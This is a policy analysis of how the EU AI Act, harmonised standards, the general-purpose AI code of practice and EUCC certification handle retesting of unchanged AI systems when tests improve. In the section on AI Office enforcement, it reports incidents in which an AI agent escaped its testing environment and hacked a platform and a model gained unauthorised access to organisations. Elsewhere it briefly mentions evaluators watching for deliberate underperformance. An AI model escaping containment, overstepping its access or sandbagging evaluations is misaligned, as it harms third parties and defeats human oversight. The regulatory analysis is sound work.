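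If the data give a provider reason to think its system does not meet the requirements, Article 20 requires it to take corrective action immediately, which can mean repairing, disabling, withdrawing or recalling the system. A new test result can therefore force a provider to act without reopening the original assessment. This also gives providers an incentive not to run new tests, since they are then less likely to find a problem they would have to act on.

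Article 72 also covers cases where neither the system nor its test has changed. CERRE describes a hospital where one AI system estimates the risk of an operation and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm about the patient afterwards. The first system's provider recalibrates it under a plan declared in advance. The alarm system may now work worse, although nobody has changed it and neither system has undergone a substantial modification. The alarm system's provider might catch the problem through its monitoring, because monitoring under Article 72 includes interactions with other AI systems where relevant.

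**Audits by the notified body.** Annex VII requires the notified body to audit the provider's quality management system periodically. During these audits, the body may run additional tests on systems it has certified, but it does not have to. If the tests show that a system no longer meets the requirements, the body must act on the certificate as Article 44 prescribes.

Annex VII requires the provider to report changes to the AI system and its quality management system, and the body to assess them. Unlike the older clause on protective equipment, it does not require the body to follow changes in the state of the art. A careful body might follow the research anyway, and the Act would let it act on what it learned, but providers and buyers could not count on that.

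**Compliant systems that present a risk.** Under Article 82, if a market surveillance authority evaluates a high-risk system and finds that it complies with the Act but still presents a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest, the authority must require the company concerned to remove the risk. The Commission then reviews whether the national measure was justified. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, has the powers of a market surveillance authority over certain systems, including many that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

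The power in Article 82 is the clearest remedy when a certificate is based on an outdated test. It covers both assessment routes, and a valid certificate is no defence for the provider. But an authority needs evidence of a real-world risk. A lower test score might persuade it to investigate, but would not be enough for it to act if, for instance, the new attacks worked only in a laboratory. Article 82 also leads to measures against the risk without requiring a new assessment, so a provider might add a human check and leave the certificate unchanged.

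### Systems already on the market

Many systems will be on sale before the new dates, and Article 111 exempts most of them. The Act's rules apply to an older high-risk system only if its design changes significantly after the relevant date. According to the recitals of the European Union's amending regulation, if the provider lawfully sold one unit before that date, further units of the same type and model may go on sale without additional certification, as long as the design stays the same.

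Providers of these systems do not have the continuing duties that Articles 8, 9 and 72 impose on providers of newer systems, and even a very poor result on a new test suite has no effect under the Act's high-risk rules. Other laws, such as data protection and product liability law, continue to apply. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities, however, have to take the steps needed to comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

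The exemption protects companies that built their products before they could know the requirements, and legal certainty is a strong argument for it. But it also gives providers a reason to leave old designs unchanged. Two identical products could face quite different rules because one first went on sale in November 2027 and the other in January 2028.

### The dispute over systems that keep changing

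Some critics doubt that a one-time assessment can work for systems whose behaviour changes. Both routes rely on documents and tests that describe how a system behaves, but an AI agent with a memory, a choice of tools and feedback from its surroundings may behave differently after a year of use, even without an update. *AI Agents Under EU Law* concludes that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts untraceably cannot currently satisfy the Act's requirements.

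The paper's conclusion depends largely on whether the agent's changes can be traced. If a provider logs how its agent adapts and has set limits in advance, the exemption for planned changes may well cover the adaptation. A provider that cannot reconstruct what changed cannot show that the agent stayed within those limits, or say which behaviour the old test results describe. The paper bases its conclusion on legal analysis and does not estimate how many agents drift in this way. It advises providers to begin with a full inventory of what the agent does, which data and systems it touches, and whom it affects.

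Another difficulty is deciding when a changed system has become a new one. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) describes a hospital system that sorts emergency patients by priority. After a disease outbreak, its provider retrains it overnight for about a month, adds fairness constraints and introduces a new kind of explanation, while the hospital's engineers make their own changes. Accuracy stays stable, and the provider insists it is the same system, but many clinicians think it is a different one and want a full re-evaluation. Twelve institutions hold licences, so treating it as a new system could be expensive.

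Ferrario proposes that a system remains the same as long as it keeps the same technical function, has the same requirements for functioning properly in its use, and meets them to the same degree. Ferrario sees a comparable structure in the Act, where the conformity assessment sets a baseline, monitoring tracks compliance with it, and a substantial modification marks the point where the old system ends.

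The Act and Ferrario's criterion give different results when a system's environment changes but its software does not. Suppose a new attack makes an unmodified system less robust in use. The system now meets its requirements to a lower degree, so on a literal reading of Ferrario's criterion it is no longer the same system. Under the Act, it remains the same system until somebody changes it. The Act's approach is easier to apply, since a change log can show whether anyone altered the software. Ferrario's criterion is closer to what a buyer cares about, but it would need a rule for how large a drop counts, since otherwise every small fluctuation would produce a new system.

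Ferrario also finds that the Act has no criterion of its own for deciding whether two stand-alone systems in use at the same time count as the same. In one of the paper's examples, a vendor offers airports two biometric systems that use the same open-source models and are equally accurate, but one is faster and costs more. This matters for retesting because, if one airport's system does badly on a new test, an airport using the other system needs to know whether the result applies to its own.

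Many updates fall well short of a substantial modification but still matter to users. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) examines cases in which the same input produces a different output after an update and even expert users cannot tell why. A doctor who has learned when to trust a system may keep trusting it in the same way after its behaviour has changed. Users would get too many notices if providers reported every update, so the paper suggests thresholds above which providers must tell them. The proposal is conceptual, with a medical illustration, and nobody has shown in practice where the thresholds should lie. After a new test, the outputs stay the same but the grounds for relying on them get weaker, so a notice to users would make sense there too.

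Defenders of the Act can rightly reply that a provider's duties continue after the initial assessment. The provider must manage risks and monitor the system for as long as it is in use, even if nobody modifies it. This reply is less convincing on who checks the system. Under internal control, the same company writes the monitoring plan, gathers the data and decides whether they show a problem. An authority can intervene, but no outsider has to examine the system on any particular date.

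The provider may not have the necessary information either. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with a bank's software and compliance teams on the duties of a provider that builds a recruitment system on another company's model. Such a provider can struggle to get the technical details it needs to show compliance, before and after the system goes on the market. The amended Article 25 requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the provider needs. That should make monitoring easier, though how much easier will depend on what the model's developer is willing to disclose.

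### The example system under each route

Suppose the face-identification system from the invented example first goes on sale in January 2028. It is a biometric system under Annex III, so its provider can choose either route if it has applied the relevant harmonised standards in full. Version 2 of the test suite appears in July 2029, and the unchanged system scores 88% on it.

If a notified body certified the system for the full four years, the certificate still has two and a half years to run, and the 88% result does not end it. At the next audit, the body may run version 2. It would then have to decide whether a system that misses about a quarter of the newer manipulations still meets the Act's robustness requirement. The 95% pass mark does not settle this, because it comes from the test suite, not the Act. If the body finds that the system falls short, it sets a deadline for a repair or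 suspends, restricts or withdraws the certificate. If it never runs version 2, the new test may not affect the certificate until the provider applies for an extension, towards January 2032.

If the provider used internal control, there is no certificate to suspend or renew. Once the provider knows about the 88% result, it has to consider it in its risk management and monitoring, and correct the system if the result gives it reason to think the system no longer meets the requirements. The provider makes that judgement itself, unless a market surveillance authority intervenes. Retraining the system on the new manipulations might require a new assessment, unless the provider had planned such retraining from the start.

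If the provider had sold its first unit in November 2027, and only to private customers, it could keep selling the same design without any assessment under the Act.

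## Harmonised standards: how a test gains legal force and how versions are replaced

The 95% pass mark in the invented example has no legal weight under the AI Act itself, but a harmonised standard could give it some. If the Commission approved a standard containing the suite, a provider whose system passed would have a strong claim to have met the Act's robustness requirement. But getting a test into a standard takes years, and replacing it with a newer version can take years more.

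### From a request to a presumption

The process starts when the Commission asks the European standards organisations for a standard. The Commission adopted its first request for AI in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law. CEN and CENELEC accepted, with a deadline of April 2025. A new request in 2025 moved the deadline to August 2026, according to a timeline on the Council of the EU's website.

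JTC 21, a joint committee of the two organisations, writes the drafts. National standards bodies send the experts, many of whom work for companies. The drafts go out for public comment, and the national bodies vote on the final text.

A standard published by CEN and CENELEC gains special legal effect only when the European Commission puts its reference (the number, year and title, without the text) in the Official Journal. According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission first reviews whether the standard accurately reflects the Act. Under Article 40 of the Act, a system that follows the standard then has a presumption of conformity for the legal requirements that the standard covers. An authority can still prove that the system falls short. A provider can also show compliance without following the standard, but this is usually more work.

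EN 18286, on quality management, was the first AI standard to complete this process. Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation, records that CEN-CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and that it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, when the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal. The last step therefore took about three months, and the whole process took almost three and a half years from the first request.

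A test outside this process can improve a product without having the same legal effect. In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) applied an assessment catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer to a system that recognises emotions in faces, used in an art installation where a film changes with the viewer's expression. The first version lacked the data to check whether it worked equally well for people of different ages and ethnic backgrounds. After they rebuilt it with better data, it met the criteria for reliability and fairness, the two of the catalogue's six areas that they examined. They conclude that such a catalogue is useful preparation but cannot replace harmonised standards.

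Some critics object to private organisations writing rules with so much legal weight. An NGO complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, that the AI standards process was not open or accountable enough. The Ombudsman's decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of the standards. It also encouraged the Commission to push the standards bodies to be more transparent.

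### Dated references and benchmarks that keep changing

A dated reference, such as "EN 18286:2026", means only that edition, while an undated one, such as "EN 18286", means the newest edition. The Commission cites harmonised standards in the Official Journal by dated reference, so a new edition gives no presumption of conformity until the Commission has reviewed and cited it.

Standards also refer to other documents, such as an ISO test method, and the Commission generally wants those references dated too. If a reference is undated, the document's owner could change what a cited standard requires without Commission review.

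A benchmark that keeps changing fits badly into this system. MLCommons, for example, plans to replace prompts in AILuminate whenever they stop working well. A standard could name a frozen copy, such as the prompts in use on 1 March 2028. Everybody would know which test counted, but the copy would go out of date and its contents would have years to leak into training data. If the standard instead named the benchmark without a date, the test would stay current, but MLCommons would in effect be editing a legal test, and two providers that followed the same edition of the standard a month apart might face different prompts.

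### How a new version replaces an old one

The Commission keeps a list of cited standards for each product law and updates it by decision. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/193* (2026), for instance, amended the medical device list for subjects including neurosurgical implants and sterilisation. When the Commission adds a new edition to a list, it usually keeps the old one there until a fixed date. During this coexistence period, manufacturers can use either edition to gain the presumption of conformity.

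The old edition no longer gives a presumption of conformity for products sold after that date. Products already sold keep their status, and a certificate does not lapse merely because a standard has changed. CEN and CENELEC set a separate date by which national bodies must withdraw conflicting national standards. That date may differ from the Commission's date, which determines when the presumption ends.

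The Commission can also withdraw a reference when there is no new edition. Under the EU's general regulation on standardisation, a member state or the European Parliament can object that a standard does not fully satisfy the law it supports, and the Commission may then restrict or remove the reference. An authority that thought a test had become dangerously outdated could use this procedure, but providers would have no standard to follow until a replacement was published.

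In June 2026 the Commission cited new standards for medical devices and diagnostics, including one on the symbols that manufacturers print on labels in place of text. According to RAPS's *Euro Roundup*, a news column from a professional society for regulatory affairs, the Commission gave companies five years, until about mid-2031, to adapt their processes. A manufacturer with hundreds of products may have to change the artwork, instructions and packaging for all of them. Five years seems reasonable, because a device labelled with the old symbols is as safe as it was before.

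The same period would be far too long for a test of new attacks. Suppose a test suite gets a new version every eighteen months, the Commission cites each one immediately, and each old version remains valid for five years after its replacement. When version 5 appeared, version 1 would have been out of date for four and a half years, yet all five versions would give the same presumption of conformity. The length of a coexistence period should therefore depend on both the cost of switching and the harm that delay could cause.

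### Where the AI Act's standards stand

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to speed up the AI standards, aiming to have them available by the last quarter of 2026. They wanted a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025).

EN 18286 met its revised deadline of August 2026, sixteen months after the original one. It was the first standard in the set to be ready, and those on risk management, cybersecurity and logging were still to come, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). If those standards arrive at the end of 2026 and the Commission again needs three months, it could cite them in spring 2027, leaving providers of Annex III systems about eight months before the requirements apply in December 2027. Because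 that start date is fixed, another delay like the earlier ones would use up those eight months.

The set will also include StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*, a report that explains how the standards fit together. It contains no requirements and will not give a presumption of conformity.

EN 18286 supports Article 17 and covers how a provider organises governance, documentation and control throughout the system's life. It sets no pass mark for any AI system, so a provider could follow it fully and still have to decide how many manipulated images its system should detect.

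The remaining standards may also leave much of that decision to providers. In its 2023 request, the Commission asked for specifications that would ensure an appropriate level of accuracy, with metrics and levels for particular kinds of system only where justified. It would be difficult to do more in standards that cover exam marking, border control and recruitment, since no single error rate suits all three.

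Article 15(2) of the AI Act requires the Commission to work with metrology and benchmarking bodies to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. A resulting benchmark has no legal force until a standard or another legal act adopts it, although it may help to show the state of the art. Article 15(3) requires providers to declare their systems' accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, so a buyer can at least see what the provider measured.

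For biometric systems, the delay affects who carries out the assessment. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) points out that providers can use internal control only if they have fully applied such standards or common specifications. Applying EN 18286 is not enough, because the standards must cover the requirements in Articles 9 to 15. If the Commission has cited no standards for those requirements and issued no common specifications by December 2027, all biometric providers will need an outside assessor.

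### Common specifications as a fallback

Article 41 allows the Commission to write common specifications if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline or deliver something inadequate. Following these specifications gives the same presumption of conformity as following a harmonised standard. A provider that does not follow them must show that its own solution is at least equivalent. The Commission must repeal them once it cites a standard that covers the same requirements.

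Common specifications could solve part of the versioning problem, because the Commission could publish the full test method in the Official Journal and amend it without waiting for a standards committee. But Article 41 lets the Commission adopt them only if it has cited no standard for the requirement and expects to cite none within a reasonable time. If a cited standard contains an old test, the Commission must therefore withdraw the citation before it can use a common specification instead. According to the recitals of the European Union's amending regulation, the common specifications were also late in July 2026.

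### What the courts have held about tests outside the published law

Two disputes, one about cigarettes and one about toys, have tested how far EU law can rely on standards that people have to buy.

An EU directive on tobacco limits the tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide from a cigarette and requires laboratories to measure them with ISO methods. These methods leave the tiny holes in the filter open, although smokers partly cover them with their fingers and lips. When the Dutch public health institute covered the holes, it measured up to 26 times the permitted amount of tar, DutchNews.nl (2022) reported. Stichting Rookpreventie Jeugd, a Dutch foundation against youth smoking, wanted the authorities to use a more realistic method and withdraw cigarettes that exceeded the limits.

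The Court of Justice ruled in February 2022, in case C-160/20. Its press release, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Filter cigarettes* (2022), sets out the main findings:

- The law may require a test from a private standard if the reference is clear, precise and predictable in its effect.
- An unpublished standard binds companies that can obtain the official text through national standards bodies. It does not bind the general public unless it appears in the Official Journal.
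- The studies that the Dutch court cited could not make the directive invalid, because they were newer than the directive.

Under the ruling's third finding, later research cannot invalidate the law that prescribed a test, even if the research shows that the test misses most of the danger. A court therefore won't retire an outdated test on that basis, and someone has to change the law instead.

The foundation then won in the Rotterdam court, which held that the ISO method did not bind it and did not measure cigarettes as people smoke them. On appeal, the case went back to the Court of Justice of the European Union as C-155/24. The Court's *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026) explains that, in April 2026, the Court held that the foundation had a right to free access to the ISO standards, at the EU's expense. But because the foundation had in fact had access to the official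 text, the ISO method bound it and it could not rely on a different one, even if the ISO method was unrealistic.

In 2018 two NGOs, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for four harmonised standards on toys and chemicals. According to Verfassungsblog (2024), the Commission refused because the standards were under copyright and it saw no overriding public interest in disclosure. The General Court upheld the refusal. On appeal, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Public.Resource.Org* (2024, case C-588/21 P) that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that an overriding public interest required the Commission to disclose the requested standards.

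### Can the test items stay secret?

None of these judgments dealt with secret test items, so their implications for AI tests have to be inferred. The inference is easiest for a standard that prints the test images in an annex. The images would be part of the standard, and the Commission could hardly refuse to disclose them. Developers could then train their systems on the images, and the test would soon measure little more than memorisation.

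The outcome is less clear if the standard describes how to select and score the images but a laboratory keeps the images secret. One can argue that the published method is the whole rule, so the laboratory need not announce which images it will use, just as a tobacco inspector need not announce which packets he will buy. Under the AI Act's notified-body route, the hidden images would also serve as evidence about robustness, not as a legal requirement.

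The comparison with cigarette packets is imperfect because the packets are samples of the product, while the images are part of the test. A provider that lost its certificate because the laboratory had added one new image could reasonably complain that it had no way to know the rule. The 2022 judgment bound manufacturers to the standard because they could obtain it, but nobody outside the laboratory could obtain the images.

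A certification body would therefore be safer if it kept only the live test images secret and published the kinds of manipulation, the share of new images, the scoring and a practice set of equal difficulty. It could release images when it retired them. It would also need to let an independent expert or a judge inspect the images that a provider had failed on, since the provider could not otherwise challenge a faulty one.

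### Writing in the test, or the procedure for choosing it

A standard could specify a particular test suite and pass mark. Competitors would then face the same test, buyers would know what a pass meant, and the Commission could review exactly what it was approving. But the test would be slow to change. The cigarette method shows how long a fixed test can stay in use after critics have found a serious gap in it. AI tests also suffer from leakage, a problem the cigarette test doesn't have.

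The other choice is for the standard to set out a procedure for choosing and updating tests. It might require a test suite that an outside laboratory has revised within the past year, with a minimum number of items for each known type of attack. The test could then change every few months without a change to the standard.

This flexibility creates problems whoever chooses the test suite. A provider that chooses its own has an incentive to pick an easy one, and under internal control nobody has to check the choice before sale. Two systems could therefore follow the same standard but pass tests of very different difficulty. If one laboratory chooses for everybody, the results are comparable, but the laboratory can change a legal test without the Commission's review, as with an undated reference. An undated reference can be lawful. The tobacco directive named its ISO standards without a year,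 and the Court still found the reference clear enough. But ISO standards change slowly, and a court might take a different view of a test that changed every month.

A combination looks more workable. The standard would fix the selection rules, the method for setting the pass mark and the length of the transition. A named body would issue numbered versions under those rules, and the Commission would check each version before it gained legal force. If that check took three months, as the last step did for EN 18286, it could keep up with a suite revised every eighteen months. The hardest part would be agreeing on the pass mark before anybody knew how difficult the next version would be.

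### The example system under both choices

Suppose a harmonised standard contains version 1 of the test suite and its 95% pass mark, and the Commission cites the standard before the example system goes on sale in January 2028. Version 2 appears in July 2029. Revising the standard takes two years, and the Commission cites the new edition in July 2031, with a coexistence period of eighteen months. The provider can rely on its 97% score on version 1 for new copies until January 2033, three and a half years after version 2 came out. An authority could use the 88% score on version 2 as evidence against the presumption of conformity, but it would have to initiate this itself.

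Suppose instead that the standard contains a procedure, and providers must run each new approved version within twelve months. The system then needs a result on version 2 by July 2030, and whether it passes depends on how the standard sets the mark:

| Rule for the pass mark | Needed on version 2 | Detected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% on every version | 380 of 400 | 352 | Fail |
| Converted by linear equating | 351 of 400 | 352 | Pass |
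| 90% on the new images alone | 144 of 160 | 119 | Fail |

If the system fails, the provider loses the presumption for copies it sells from then on. It can repair the system or try to show in another way that the system is robust enough. If the provider used internal control, it is unclear whether it must now go to a notified body, because Article 43 does not address a provider that met the standard at its first assessment but no longer does.

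## The EU code of practice for general-purpose models: a duty to evaluate without a certificate

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to evaluate the models with protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. Providers must also reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act does not put these models through a conformity assessment, so their providers cannot obtain a certificate and, unlike providers that rely on a harmonised standard, cannot look up which edition applies.

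These duties apply only to models with "systemic risk", meaning risk that comes from the most advanced capabilities and could spread widely through the economy or society. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

### A voluntary way to comply

Article 55 does not specify what makes an evaluation good, so the Commission appointed independent experts to lead the writing of a code of practice, which it published in July 2025. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) set out the part on systemic risk in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*. In their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to meet these duties.

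The Commission has confirmed that the code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. But following it does not create a presumption of conformity, and according to the chapter, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Only a harmonised standard could create that presumption, and none exists yet for these duties.

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Euronews (2025) reported that Meta refused to sign, claiming that the code restricts innovation, but still has to comply with the Act.

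### When a provider has to evaluate again

Before releasing a model, a signatory carries out a full risk assessment. The assessment must cover at least four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation of people. The signatory evaluates the model, estimates each risk and decides whether it is acceptable. If not, the signatory adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.

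The provider reports the results to the AI Office in a Model Report, which must justify the decision to release the model and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Neither a certificate nor a declaration of conformity under the Act's high-risk rules has to include such conditions.

Several events can require further work after release:

| Event | What the provider owes | Deadline |
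|---|---|---|
| A deliberate change to the model undermines the justification | New assessment and updated report | Before the changed model goes on the market |
| A serious incident, or a much better evaluation method, undermines the justification | New assessment and updated report | "Within a reasonable amount of time" |
| Six months pass (most capable models only) | New assessment and updated report | Every six months, with exceptions |
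| Twelve months pass | Review of the provider's overall safety framework | Every twelve months, or sooner if there are grounds |

The second row covers changes to the test when the product stays the same. The chapter's examples of grounds for an update include developments that "materially improve the state of the art of model evaluation methods" and developments that weaken the link between test results and behaviour outside the test. A provider may therefore have to reopen its assessment of an unchanged model, which the rules on substantial modification never require. The provider can keep any parts of the old assessment that are still appropriate, so it does not have to repeat every test.

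Exemptions weaken the six-month rule. A provider does not have to send an update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed since the last report. It is also exempt if it will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to an earlier one for every risk. For an unchanged model, retesting therefore depends on somebody noticing that evaluation methods have improved and judging the improvement to be material, and the provider makes that judgement first. The provider must also run lighter evaluations throughout the model's life, but it chooses what triggers them, which may be a date, a stage of development or wider access for users.

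As under the high-risk rules, a provider might prefer not to look for better tests. The chapter makes this harder by requiring the provider to search for relevant information, for example through literature reviews. The provider must also give independent evaluators free access to its most capable released models and to the versions of those models with the fewest safeguards. It may not normally delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. An outsider can therefore produce the evidence that makes an update necessary.

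### Quality of the evaluations

The chapter does not require a particular benchmark or set a pass mark. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had already said not to expect performance indicators in the final version. Each provider defines its own measurable levels of risk, including at least one that its model has not reached, and explains which levels it considers acceptable. It must also add a safety margin for errors such as tests that underestimate the model.

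The code requires results to be accurate within the test, informative about behaviour outside it, and reproducible. Evaluators must try to bring out the model's full abilities, for instance by giving it more computing time or better tools, and watch for deliberate underperformance. They must also match the skills of likely attackers and the setup in which customers will use the model. Matching the customers' setup settles much of the argument about harnesses, because a provider cannot choose a bare test setup if its customers will run the model with extensive tools and memory.

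Under the chapter, at least 20 business days is appropriate for designing, running and analysing the evaluations for most risks and methods. The provider must also include independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar enough to one already judged safe or the provider has searched properly and found nobody qualified.

### Relying on a similar model

A provider can avoid some of this work by comparing its model with a "safe reference model". The reference model must either have completed the full assessment or have been on the market before the code was published. The provider must know the reference model's design and safeguards well, and there must be no other reason to think that model's risks are unacceptable.

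The new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk if the provider foresees no materially different way for the harm to occur, the model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant, up-to-date capability benchmarks (apart from negligible or harmless differences), and no other known difference would materially increase the risk. The provider then doesn't need outside evaluators for that risk, but it must still run the benchmarks used in the comparison.

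This saves work when a company releases a smaller version of a model it has already examined. But an older model can serve as a reference even if it never went through the code's full process. The comparison is also of little use if the benchmarks are saturated.

If a new test shows, even years later, that the reference model's risks may be unacceptable, that model loses its reference status, and the provider has six months to find another one or complete the work it skipped. Few certification schemes would act on related products in this way when one product gets a bad result. Six months is short by the standards of EU product law, but it is still a long time if the provider's model is helping people plan cyberattacks.

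### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce these duties for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen explained in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission wanted to know how much access developers give outside evaluators and how they monitor models after release.

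Some requests concerned two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, says the office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to the incidents.

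In November the Commission asked both companies how they had changed their risk assessments in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). This is close to asking whether they had followed the code's update rule. By 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies, and formal investigations could open that month (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

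None of these steps has yet produced a decision on whether a particular evaluation was good enough. The office has few people to make such decisions. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the office's evaluation unit at 36 staff, while the chapter's chairs had wanted 100 in the AI safety unit. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several civil society groups complain that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify evaluation results.

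### Can a provider know what is good enough?

A duty to evaluate models according to current science avoids the main weakness of a certificate, which can stay in force after the results behind it are outdated. But it gives providers less legal certainty, because they have to choose their evaluations before release and may learn only afterwards whether the AI Office considers them adequate.

The chapter defines "best practice" as the methods that providers of these models accept as best at a given time, and "state of the art" as the forefront of research and technology, beyond best practice. A provider that copies its most careful competitor may therefore not be doing enough. A new evaluation method from one respected laboratory might count as state of the art under the code immediately, but not yet under Article 8, which holds high-risk systems only to the "generally acknowledged" state of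 the art.

Defenders of the code can reply that it narrows the doubt considerably. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the chapter as the clearest statement yet of how the EU expects developers to test their models. The European Commission has promised to focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the code, which should make enforcement more predictable. For outside comparison, METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, shows how a developer might turn the chapter into a working policy.

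This reply is largely right about procedure. A provider can check whether it hired outside evaluators, gave them enough time, sent its report and recorded each update. The reference models also help, because the provider can compare two known models instead of answering an open question about acceptable risk.

They help least with a model more capable than any before it, where the doubt matters most. Suppose a developer tests such a model for hacking ability and finds it below its own danger level. A month later, an outside team gives the model better tools and triples its score. This is plausible, since two settings nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. Either the first evaluation fell short of the state of the art, and the developer has broken the code, or the outside team advanced the state of the art, and the developer only needs to update its report. The chapter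 doesn't specify how to tell these two cases apart.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the chapter's requirement with what eight developers reported about their testing methods. Such a comparison can show that a company left out a technique its competitors used, but not how much effort would have been enough.

A provider has some protection if better methods appear after it runs an evaluation. The chapter treats better methods as a reason to update a report, which suggests that an evaluation should be judged by the methods available at the time. Signatories must also keep a record of their reasons for relying on a particular method, so a careful provider would have dated evidence of what it knew. The AI Office could reduce the remaining doubt by publishing dated examples of evaluations it had accepted or rejected. The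 chairs made a similar request, asking for a review of the chapter about every two years and for ongoing guidance from the office in between.

### Building a high-risk system on a changing model

When a company builds a high-risk system on one of these models, its conformity assessment describes the system at one moment. The model's provider, meanwhile, keeps testing the model, adding safeguards and releasing new versions.

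Suppose a recruitment company assesses its CV-ranking system in December 2027. The following March, the provider of the underlying model learns from a better test that the model gives too much help with chemical weapons, and adds a filter. The filter also blocks some harmless text about chemistry, and the system starts to rank chemists lower. The provider has followed the code and the recruitment company has changed nothing, but the company's test results no longer describe the product it sells. Whether this counts as a substantial modification may depend on what the company foresaw in its first assessment.

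The evaluations under the code concern weapons, cyberattacks and other large-scale risks. They reveal almost nothing about whether a system ranks applicants fairly, so they would not have warned the company. The full Model Report goes to the AI Office, and the public receives a summary only where this helps to assess or reduce systemic risk. Under the code's separate transparency chapter, signatories commit to keeping their documentation up to date and giving relevant information to companies that build on the model, according to the European Commission (2025). The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains that the standard form includes technical specifications, datasets and energy use. A company that wants evaluation results or advance notice of new filters should probably put this in the written agreement that the amended Article 25 requires.

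The recruitment company could also ask the provider for a frozen version of the model, which would keep the company's own test results valid for longer. But if a later evaluation shows that its risks are unacceptable, the provider may have to restrict or withdraw that version, and the company would then have a valid assessment for a system that no longer runs. To prepare for this, the company could keep a fixed set of test job applications and run them on every new version before switching.

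### The example system under the code's approach

The code does not cover the invented face-identification system, which has a single purpose, but the code's approach would give a different result from a certificate. Suppose the provider sets its own minimum score at 95% of manipulated images and releases the system in January 2028 with a report of its 97% score. When version 2 of the test appears in July 2029, the six-month rule does not apply, because the system has not changed. But if version 2 is a material improvement in testing, the provider has to update its report within a reasonable time. It can reuse the result on the 240 retained images and test the system only on the 160 new ones. The overall score of 88% is below the provider's own minimum, so the provider has to repair the system, restrict its use or stop selling it.

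The result depends on a limit that the provider chose. If the provider had promised only to beat the reference panel's average, which was 86% on version 2 in the earlier calculation, the same 88% would have been acceptable. The AI Office could challenge that choice, but buyers would have no certificate showing which limit the provider had used.

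## Common Criteria certificates and the Cyber Resilience Act: retesting an unchanged product

Makers of bank cards, passport chips and payment terminals have sold products with security certificates from outside bodies for decades, while attacks on those products kept improving. The EU's scheme for security certificates, the EUCC, has a separate procedure for re-examining an unchanged product when attacks improve, which the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems lack.

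*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) sets out the EUCC scheme, which is based on the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of hardware and software. Certification is voluntary unless another law requires it. According to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, certification bodies have been able to issue EUCC certificates since February 2025.

### What the laboratory tests

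A company that wants a certificate first writes a security target, which lists its security claims for one product. It can base the target on a protection profile, a ready-made set of requirements for a category such as payment terminals. An independent laboratory then examines the design, tests the product and looks for ways to break it. A certification body reviews the laboratory's report and decides whether to issue the certificate. The scheme does not allow companies to assess their own products.

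The laboratory mainly tests resistance to attack, on a scale from 1 to 5. Levels 1 and 2 earn a certificate marked "substantial", and levels 3 to 5 earn one marked "high". The laboratory judges whether an attacker of a given strength could succeed, rather than measuring what share of attacks the product stops. It rates each attack by what it requires, such as time, skill and equipment. A product with a known weakness may still pass if exploiting that weakness would take a stronger attacker than the product's level assumes. Evaluators call such a weakness a residual vulnerability.

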